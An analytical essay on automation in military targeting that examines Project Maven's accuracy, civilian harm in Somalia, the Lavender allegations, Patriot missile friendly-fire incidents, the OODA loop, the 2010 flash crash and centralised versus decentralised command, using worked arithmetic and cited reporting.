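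The system has a narrow task and a goal that nobody disputes, which is to keep the aircraft from hitting a mountain. It can also measure the inputs it needs, which are the aircraft's position, speed and direction. Its terrain map is a shared database, like the one that caused so much trouble at Minab, but an entry from 2013 is still correct because mountains don't move.

Its designers also ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The computer therefore waits until a pilot would have almost no time left to react. Pilots would switch it off if it interrupted ordinary low flying.

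Even with a narrow task and a clear goal, automation needs good sensors to reduce errors. Boeing's MCAS software, which automatically pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX airliner, relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the wings to the air. False sensor readings contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Targeting meets few of these conditions. Whether a building is a lawful target depends on who uses it and for what. This can change in a week, and cameras do not measure it directly.

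### Twenty soldiers and two thousand

The best-known evidence that Maven improves targeting comes from Scarlet Dragon, the series of exercises in which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System and about 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco (2024), who interviewed participants and attended one of the exercises, makes this comparison in *Building the Tech Coalition*.

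Probasco's comparison of the two cells measures labour and gives no error rate for either. The general in charge judged the project by the efficiency of its targeting. The 2003 campaign was also not a high standard of accuracy, as Garlasco's fifty failed strikes on Iraqi leaders show. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Maven cut the time between detecting a target and engaging it from hours to minutes in an exercise, but this gain in speed does not show how often the target was the right one.

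Exercises are also easier than war, most importantly because there are no civilians to mistake for targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 test in which a program searched satellite images and suggested a target. Soldiers confirmed that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. This tests whether software can find a tank, but not whether it can tell a school from a military building.

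Probasco gives some reasons to expect fewer errors. Without Maven, staff collect data, match weapons to targets and pass on requests by hand, and each step is a chance to make a mistake. Soldiers also switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy had fallen. When a change in the weather made one algorithm worse, they worked with its developers to improve it. So automation bias is not inevitable, at least when users find out quickly whether the machine was right, as they do on a firing range.

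According to Probasco, the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour includes decisions to dismiss targets, which also makes it sound less alarming. A system that rejected 900 bad proposals an hour would be useful.

### How accurate is Maven?

In figures published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts in the XVIII Airborne Corps. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports both figures and says the system was trained mostly on data from deserts and did worse elsewhere. According to *The world this wiki*, a personal website, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked against a background of jungle instead of dust. *Point, click, destroy* reports that snow and tanks with their turrets blown off confused the algorithms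 in Ukraine.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports an accuracy of about 80% a week after combat trials began in 2017. That is higher than the later 60%, but the tests used different images and objects, so the figures do not show whether accuracy rose or fell.

The 2024 figures are probably too low for today's models. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven* (2026), says in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026) that engineers were already retraining algorithms overnight in the first weeks of the war in Ukraine. CSIS says that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the Scarlet Dragon comparison. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's computer-vision models, now evaluates models formally and had accredited two when MeriTalk published *NGA Expands Maven AI System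 in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. But the 2024 comparison appears to be the latest public comparison of Maven with human analysts.

Even a machine that is worse than people can help them, depending on how a force combines the two. Suppose the machine finds 60% of targets, analysts find 84%, and their misses are independent. If both search every image, they miss 0.4 × 0.16 = 6.4% of targets and find about 94%. But if the analysts look only at what the machine has marked, the pair finds 0.6 × 0.84 ≈ 50%, fewer than either finds alone. The second arrangement saves far more labour, so a force under pressure to cut staff will tend to choose it.

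Detection rates also leave out false alarms. Maven still produced about ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine, according to *The world this wiki*. If each square kilometre also held one real target, and Maven found 60% of them, only about one detection in 18 would be right, and people would have to reject the other 17.

### Somalia before and after Maven

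Strikes in war are a better test than exercises, and one country offers a rough before-and-after comparison. Maven's algorithms reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, compared civilian harm in the two years before and the two years after. Airwars builds its records from local reports, social media, official statements and other public sources. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, from which the deaths per strike follow:

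| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

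The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this may be due to chance. If the true share had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would still appear roughly a quarter of the time.

Besides Maven, the rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who then commanded American special operations forces in Africa, said in The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* that the burden of proof had "changed dramatically", and that the command carried out strikes it would previously have rejected. The Pentagon also let lower-level commanders approve strikes, according to Semafor's *Why US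 airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. American airstrikes rose from 14 in 2016 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019.

These changes could easily explain the whole increase. They also blur the comparison, because the looser rules already applied in the last nine months of the "before Maven" period. A more informative comparison would be between those nine months and the next nine, when the rules were the same but Maven was present, although the numbers would be small.

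Analysts did not always use Maven when they had it. The first algorithms processed each frame of video separately, so the boxes they drew around objects flickered on and off, and they marked everything in view. Manson says in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that analysts soon stopped using them and started again only after the project sent someone to work alongside them. Even after operators began to find the software useful, more than half of its detections were wrong. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot distinguish them from other strikes.

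The death counts are uncertain too. By early 2020 US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139. Bolduc said the military treated any man of military age as a legitimate target if he was with suspected militants in certain areas, a rule that would leave many mistakes out of the official figures. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so some of the rise in Airwars' data could reflect a change in who was counting.

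The Intercept published a version of Shabibi's analysis under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline is true, but it suggests that AI caused the rise, which the data cannot establish. Shabibi's more careful claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is sound. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but these figures don't support that claim.

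A strike in Syria shows more directly how better detection can lead to harm. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected this and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander was wrong about who was in it. If the software had been less sensitive, the men might not have been attacked.

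Automated detection can save lives. In a raid in Somalia, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. Better detection shows commanders more real threats, but it also gives them more innocent people to mistake for threats unless they get better at telling the two apart.

### Lavender's 10 per cent

Israel's Lavender system is the best-known software meant to identify people as enemies. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said the army approved its wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct.

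If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The number killed by mistake could be lower, because the army did not strike everyone on the list. It could also be higher because, according to the officers, commanders sometimes loosened the criteria. The error rate in a sample checked under strict criteria would then be a poor guide to the error rate among names added later.

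The Israeli military disputes this description of Lavender. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man. Kahn and colleagues think such reports were probably wrong. No outside body has published an audit that would settle the matter, so the 10% figure remains an allegation about an internal test.

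Even if the 10% figure is correct, it does not measure the harm to civilians. The officers also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, which the military denies. Under a rule like that, a strike on a correctly identified militant could kill more civilians than a strike on a misidentified man who was alone.

### Ten times as many targets

Automation can lower the error rate and still cause more errors if it also increases the number of strikes. Suppose a force strikes 100 targets a day and 4% of the strikes are mistakes, or 4 a day. New software halves the error rate to 2% but lets the force strike 1,000 targets a day. The force now makes 20 mistakes a day, five times as many. To keep the number at 4, the software would have to reduce the error rate to 0.4%.

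According to CSIS, an anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times as fast and language models add a further factor of five. If a force used all of that speed to strike more targets, its error rate would have to fall to a fiftieth of the original, or 0.08%, to keep the number of errors from rising. Manson's reporting suggests that checks are weakening instead. GZERO Media (2026) says that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from 1,000 a day to 5,000, while the ability to cross-check them was "quietly eroding".

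This arithmetic holds only if a faster force strikes more targets in total. If a campaign has a fixed list of 10,000 targets, halving the error rate cuts the mistakes from 400 to 200, whether the campaign lasts ten days or a hundred. Supporters can fairly say that a quicker campaign against the same list would be better for civilians. In practice, lists tend to grow, because one purpose of Maven is to find more targets.

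Analysts may also know less about the added targets. Suppose they are wrong about 2% of their first 1,000 targets, which they know well, and 5% of the next 4,000. The overall error rate rises from 2% to 4.4%, even though neither the software nor the analysts have become worse at judging a given target.

However, making more errors does not amplify each one. If the force makes 20 unrelated errors a day instead of 4, each one still hits a single site. The harm grows because there are more errors, and the right remedy is better accuracy.

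Speed amplifies an error when the same mistake is repeated more times before anyone notices it. Suppose a model confuses water tankers with fuel tankers in 1% of strikes, and the force takes a week to notice. At 100 strikes a day the fault causes 7 mistaken strikes, and at 1,000 a day it causes 70. The model might still have a lower average error rate than the people it replaced. Abraham's sources described a possible fault of this kind in Lavender, which they said sometimes marked people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The software could make this mistake about every second-hand phone in Gaza, rather than about one phone as a human analyst might.

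### Who should watch whom?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several problems with automation in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people, so the operator ends up with the hardest cases. The operator also gets less practice at them, because the machine does the routine work. The operator must also watch for rare faults, although people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge wrote that the person checking the machine's decisions has "an impossible task" if designers chose the machine because it makes better decisions than people.

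Maven seems to be moving people into that position. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers counted six points where a person took part in a targeting decision. With Maven, computers replaced the person at three of these points and left them only supervising at a fourth. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions one after another: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

The F-16's collision-avoidance system escapes most of these ironies because it reverses the usual roles. The pilot flies while the computer does the monitoring, which people do badly. Software could monitor targeting in the same way, by checking for reasons not to strike.

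Some of these checks would be very simple. Manson describes an American team in Afghanistan in 2001 whose targeting device ran out of battery. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the strike hit the Americans. A program that refused to send the sender's own position as a target would have prevented this. Such a program would have had good sensors and an undisputed goal, and people would almost never have had a reason to overrule it.

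Checking old target records is harder but looks feasible. According to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026), computer-vision models already help analysts track changes at particular places over time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are wrong, and a model flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the sound ones. It would flag about 59 records, of which 9 would be wrong. That is roughly one in six or seven, compared with one in fifty in the earlier example of warnings based only on age. At two hours each, analysts could check all 59 in about 120 hours, instead of 2,000 for the whole list, though they would miss the one wrong record the model didn't flag.

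Such a model adds independent evidence because it looks at a new image instead of the old record. It would be less independent if its developers had trained it on images labelled from the same target database, since it might then learn to label a walled school beside a naval base as a naval building. Asking a language model to summarise the record, or running a second model on the same old photograph, would add even less. A search of public maps, school websites and aid groups' lists would add more, because it might show what a building is used for, which an image often cannot.

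It also helps if officers can tell which reports come from machines. The NGA now labels some intelligence products as entirely machine-generated, according to Station HYPO. The label could stop an officer from counting the same model's output as both a detection and a human confirmation, though it does not make the report more accurate.

A check also needs some power to stop a strike, since commanders before the Iran war could bypass the warnings about old data. For fixed sites, the software could block strikes on any target whose recent images no longer match its record until someone has reviewed the target. A commander with an urgent reason could still lift the block, but only for one building at a time and with the new photograph on the screen.

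## Does faster adjustment stop errors from growing?

No check on target records will catch everything, so another remedy is to correct mistakes quickly. A column that takes the wrong road can turn round if its commander notices within five minutes, but if nobody notices until evening, it may be out of fuel among enemy forces.

The best-known version of this idea comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned military theorist, who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. In the popular version, the side that goes round the loop faster wins, because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. The loop should also correct errors, since every action produces something new to observe. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) describes it as an ongoing,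 self-correcting process.

Johnson thinks the popular version of Boyd's loop puts too much weight on speed. Boyd cared most about orientation, which depends on experience, culture and new information, and affects what people notice as well as what they decide. A pilot who is already sure that an aircraft is hostile can go round the loop quickly and reach the same wrong answer each time. Johnson cites critics who say that the loop is of little use beyond air combat, for instance in an insurgency or a nuclear standoff, and that it would be hard to prove wrong, but defends it as a helpful analogy. The narrower claim that quick correction keeps errors small is easier to test.

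### Correcting on old news

Suppose that in each period a commander corrects a fraction k of the last observed error. If the commander sees each error without delay, the next error is (1 − k) times the present one. With k = 0.3, 70% of the error is left after each correction. With k = 1.2, the commander overshoots by 20%, and the next correction reduces the error to 4% of its original size. The error dies out for any k between 0 and 2.

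Now suppose that news arrives one period late, so that the next error equals the present error minus k times the previous one. The error then dies out only if k is between 0 and 1. The table starts from an error of 1, with no error before it:

| Period | k = 0.3, news one period late | k = 1.2, news one period late | k = 1.2, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
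| 2 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −1.40 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.19 | −1.16 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.91 | 0.00 |
| 9 | −0.01 | −2.55 | 0.00 |

For example, a gun crew's first shell lands 100 metres too far. The crew fires a second shell before the observer's report arrives, and it also lands 100 metres too far. The crew then shortens its aim by 100 metres, and the third shell hits the target. But now the observer reports that the second shell landed 100 metres too far. If the crew shortens its aim again, it corrects the same mistake twice, and the fourth shell lands 100 metres short. This is the case of k = 1, in which the error swings for ever without growing or shrinking.

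Deciding faster can therefore make errors grow if reports do not also speed up. Suppose reports take an hour to arrive, as they did on the Somme. A headquarters that makes one correction an hour is one period behind, and its errors die out as long as it corrects less than 100% of each reported error. If it makes a correction every half hour, it is two periods behind and the limit falls to 62%. With a correction every twelve minutes, the limit is 28%. If a commander always corrects 80% of the reported error, errors die out at the hourly pace but grow at the two faster ones.

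The headquarters can avoid this problem by making smaller corrections, by allowing for earlier corrections whose effects it has not yet seen, or by getting its reports sooner. Supporters of automated command can fairly say that it speeds up reports as well as decisions, but this is truer of reports on a vehicle's position than of reports on who was inside a building when a bomb hit it.

### A third of a second at Dhahran

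The Patriot, an American air-defence system, has had both kinds of trouble. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a rounding error.

When a Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next, and the radar then looks only in that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds with only 24 bits of precision. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals, so the computer lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every tick. By the time of the attack,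 the battery had been running for over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks:

| Hours running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 metres |

A Patriot could no longer track a Scud after about 20 hours, when the range gate had shifted by 50%. At Dhahran the shift was five times as large. (These distances assume a speed of 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud.)

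The computer updates the range gate in a fast loop, predicting where the target will be, checking that position by radar, and then predicting again. The loop's speed didn't help, because every prediction relied on the same faulty clock.

A slower loop, run by the Army's Patriot office in Alabama, could have caught the fault. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder. American commanders had decided against attaching portable ones because they feared this would shut the system down, but Israeli commanders attached them. On February 11 the office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long. Engineers had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place, but in this war most batteries stayed put to guard ports, airfields and cities.

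The office released corrected software on February 16, five days after receiving the data. But the Army then had to arrange wartime transport, and the software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

Restarting the system was a much simpler remedy and had been available all along. It took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. A battery that restarted every eight hours would have been out of operation for at most four and a half minutes a day. On February 21 the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not say how long was too long. Officials had never worked this out, although the calculation is simple. If the gate shifts 20% in eight hours, it shifts 50% in twenty.

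Dhahran is good evidence for faster adjustment, because the error grew slowly and predictably, and a message containing one number would have fixed it. It was also a shared error, since any Patriot left running long enough would have had it. It is less certain that a working radar would have saved the soldiers, because outside scientists disputed how often Patriots stopped Scuds.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

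The Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each shot, or an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, reports that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower, where friendly aircraft fly. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the system since the late 1970s, thinks the Patriot's apparent success in 1991 led the Army to trust the automatic mode too much. The Army then cut its crews' training and experience.

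Early on March 23, 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The computer of a Patriot air-defence system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide what to do. They fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed the Tornado's two airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

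The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have corrected its error within a few observations, reclassifying the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) analyses the accident using Leveson's theory of safety as control, in which an action can be unsafe simply because it comes too early.

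Speed was only one of eight factors the inquiry listed. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have covered only those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without the cockpit showing it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the sky. The inquiry thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado, which supports centralising information. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American inquiry put more weight on the transponder and found no negligence.

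Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes the Tornado case as a failure in "a single battery's identification system", whereas a fault in an AI model would affect every unit that uses it. The warning about AI is reasonable, but the contrast is doubtful. The criteria that led the Patriot to misidentify the Tornado were generic, so other batteries in Iraq and Kuwait probably had them too.

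Commanders adjusted quickly after the Tornado shootdown, telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had taken a second look. Ten days later, this precaution contributed to another death.

On April 2, Patriot radars near Karbala showed what looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher ready fired. It destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Under the new procedure, readying the launchers in automatic mode allowed them to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

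Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, each report made the others "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley says that radar interference made a nonexistent missile appear on radar, and that the Patriot's own seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. On either account, agreement between the batteries was a poor check because both used the same kind of radar and software.

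### What the crews learned

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) cites an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had seen the false tracks before the invasion, but that nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs, a television reporter, was with one Patriot battalion before the war when a contractor burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", after the battalion's radar had shown a Navy jet as a missile. Twelve years after Dhahran, the Army was still struggling to record what its Patriots did, and none of that battalion's data recorders was working on the night White died.

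Riggs's unnamed sources also describe two successes. A second F/A-18 was flying with White's, and a battery about 100 miles further south received orders to fire at it. Its officers had more time, so they checked the flight data first and did not fire. The next day, the crew that had killed White saw fifteen missiles on its screen at once and lost contact with headquarters. The officers had authority to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the system. If the sources are right, the crew had adjusted within a day, though mostly because they had learned what the system could get wrong.

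The Air Force made a much larger correction by taking away the Patriots' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took them out of the war, because a ballistic missile usually arrives before anyone can get permission. The correction may therefore have overshot, as in the model, but Iraq fired no more missiles that would have tested it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged the Patriots a "substantial success" against missiles. The Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened their areas and almost certainly stopped them all. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days. Suppose a battery recognises every real missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so almost a third of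 its alarms would be false.

The board and Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, suggested remedies that don't require anyone to act faster. The board wanted better identification of friendly aircraft and more control for operators. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Coyle suggested stricter rules for firing because almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British.

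More human control would not end friendly fire either. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter with a pilot on board probably shot down three American jets on March 2, 2026.

Hawley reports that the Army has since taught its crews to question the system's classifications, but says that training is still too short and similar errors still occur in tests. A general described the difficulty of supervising such a system as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that people can do it reliably at all.

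Formal inquiries are usually too slow to help in the same war. Central Command took more than twenty months to release its summary of White's death. In December 2024, an American cruiser shot down a Navy F/A-18 and nearly hit another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic. The Navy published its findings almost a year later, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

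### When fast systems react to each other

Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports a third accident in 2003, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter. The fighter's crew believed the radar belonged to an enemy battery and bombed it in response. Each side reacted to what the other seemed to be doing, much as Fighter Command reacted to its own aircraft at Barking Creek.

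Paul Scharre, an analyst and former Pentagon official, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that automated forces on opposing sides could escalate in this way before anyone could stop them. He called this a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010.

That afternoon an investment fund was selling many E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the fund's program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and then began selling them rapidly to one another. This increased trading volume, so the program sold faster.

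Suppose, as a simplification, that each contract the fund sells leads to m contracts of trading in the next minute. The program then sells another 0.09 × m contracts, so its sales grow each minute if m is above about 11. The program adjusted every minute, but trading volume was the wrong measure to follow, because contracts changing hands among the same few traders did not mean that there were more real buyers.

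A five-second pause in trading stopped the fall. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the exchange automatically halted E-Mini trading at 2:45:28 p.m. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. In June regulators approved wider "circuit breakers", which CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes as a five-minute halt in any stock whose price moves 10% within five minutes. Regulators were still working out what had happened, since CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the full findings to September 30.

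The crash helps to explain how speed affects escalation. Suppose two forces each respond to the other's last move with one that is 10% stronger. After twenty moves, the fighting is 6.7 times as intense, whether a move takes a day or a second. The fighting escalates because each response is stronger than the last, but the speed of the moves determines whether leaders have twenty days or twenty seconds to stop it. If each response were 10% weaker than the last, the fighting would die down, and it would do so sooner if the moves were faster.

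The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes circuit breakers for the battlefield. Treaties would require every country's military AI to scale back attacks but continue surveillance when a measure of escalation rose too quickly. The measure might combine the numbers of combatants, fronts and weapon types.

The main difficulty, which the authors acknowledge, is that nobody can halt two armies the way an exchange can halt everyone's trading. A country that expected to win quickly would have good reason to ignore the circuit breaker or to attack in ways that did not trigger it. Even in the market, restricting trading on only one exchange may do harm. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early theory that the crash was worse because the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading under a rule that other exchanges did not have. A force that pauses alone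 during an attack could suffer much greater harm.

War is also slower than the market in most respects, because tanks need fuel and launchers need reloading. Rodriguez's summary of an interview with Scharre makes this point and adds that the danger is likely to be greatest in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed. Missile defence is probably another exception. Unlike battles, prices are also visible to everyone and can recover. The flash crash shows that automated systems can spiral by reacting to one another, but it provides little evidence of how likely this is between armies.

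### What no adjustment can undo

In the algebra at the start, a later correction can remove an error. That works for a gun's aim, a range gate or a share price. But if the first shell hits a school, correcting the aim protects only the people the second shell would otherwise have hit.

Patriot crews have a last chance to correct an error, because they can abort a missile in flight. An Army board thought the officer who gave the order on April 2 had enough evidence to abort, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thinks this judgment relies unfairly on hindsight, and doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

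It is usually better to wait before an irreversible act if the next observation is likely to settle the question, but waiting can also be dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a target is friendly. A short wait would reveal the truth but let a real missile get closer. If killing a friendly crew and letting a missile through are equally bad, waiting is worthwhile unless it adds more than 25 percentage points to the chance that a real missile gets through (0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25). If the missile might carry chemical weapons, and letting it through would be 25 times as bad as killing a friendly crew, the limit falls to 1 percentage point. Crews in Kuwait expected such weapons, which makes their haste easier to understand.

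A force can reduce this conflict by doing the reversible steps quickly and keeping the irreversible one separate. Strategic Air Command did so in June 1980, when it started its bombers' engines on a false warning and then shut them down. The standby order of 2003 was meant to do the same, but it left "ready" and "fire" as a single step. With two steps, the crews could have prepared their launchers while somebody checked whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile.

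## Do decentralised command and slower review do better?

Separating "ready" from "fire" slows only the last step of an attack. Critics of automated command usually want more. Some want a slower review of every strike, and others want the people closest to the fighting to make more decisions. A force can do either without the other. A central headquarters can spend all day reviewing one target, and a platoon leader who doesn't need permission can fire in seconds.

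### What mission command needs

Suppose a general wants a division across a river by dawn, and the headquarters map wrongly shows that a certain bridge can carry tanks. If the order names the bridge, the column drives to it. Under mission command, the order gives only the aim, so the first officer to arrive can see that the bridge is too weak and look for a ford. The mistake then delays the attack by an hour instead of ruining it. Delegation may also make it less likely that every unit makes the same mistake, because three battalions that choose their own routes will probably not all choose the weak bridge.

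The first protection works only if the people with authority know more than headquarters does. An officer standing at a bridge does, but the crew that launches a cruise missile at a building hundreds of kilometres away usually knows less about it than an analyst at a desk. Letting the missile's crew decide would not have saved the school in Minab, because the knowledge that mattered belonged to the analyst who had noticed the changes in 2019.

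Local units can also see too little of the war. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) warn in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, that fast, decentralised targeting may wear an enemy down without defeating it. They cite some evidence from Ukraine that the hunt for drone crews can divert surveillance from supply hubs, which matter more. A higher headquarters might do better by bombing the railway yards and bridges that bring the drones forward. They also note that a brigade might want to destroy a mobile phone mast that enemy drones use, without knowing that friendly troops or civilians depend on it.

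### Hunting missiles that were not there

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, some of the people on the spot had a better case than their commanders. The coalition feared that Iraq would fire Scud missiles at Israel from its western desert, so it committed a large force of aircraft to finding the launchers. Ritchie, in *The RAF's Experience of Command and Control in Operation Telic*, an official historian's account of the British part in the war, compares two groups of Harrier jets:

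| | Harriers hunting Scuds in the west | Harriers based in Kuwait for other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sorties | 290 | 367 |
| Sorties that released weapons | 32 (11%) | 117 (32%) |

There were no Scuds in western Iraq. A reconnaissance squadron that had been searching for their hiding places asked to photograph Baghdad and other cities instead, but staff at the air operations centre argued against it, because senior commanders still expected an attack on Israel.

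Ritchie uses the Scud hunt to defend central control. A central commander can move aircraft to wherever the need is greatest, while aircraft that belong to one unit or task are hard to reassign. That is true in general, but in this case the senior commanders themselves kept the aircraft in the west. Their caution was defensible, since a single Scud landing in Israel might have widened the war. But the crews had reason to doubt the plan well before their commanders changed it, and they had no authority to act on that doubt.

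### British officers in the operations centre

The main evidence for slower review comes from the same war. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, a former senior duty officer in the coalition's air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, wrote a study of how the centre handled time-sensitive targets, which a force must hit soon or lose, such as a moving missile launcher. The US Air Force was trying to strike them in under ten minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003).

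British officers led some of the centre's shifts. Artificial Bureaucracy quotes Fyfe as saying that their "more reserved, conservative personalities" had "a very positive dampening effect" on the pace of operations. American leaders pressed ahead, while the British reviewed the risks and benefits again before approving a strike. Fyfe reported no friendly fire and no significant collateral damage on the British-led shifts, and said that the British officer in charge had often kept the operation from moving too fast.

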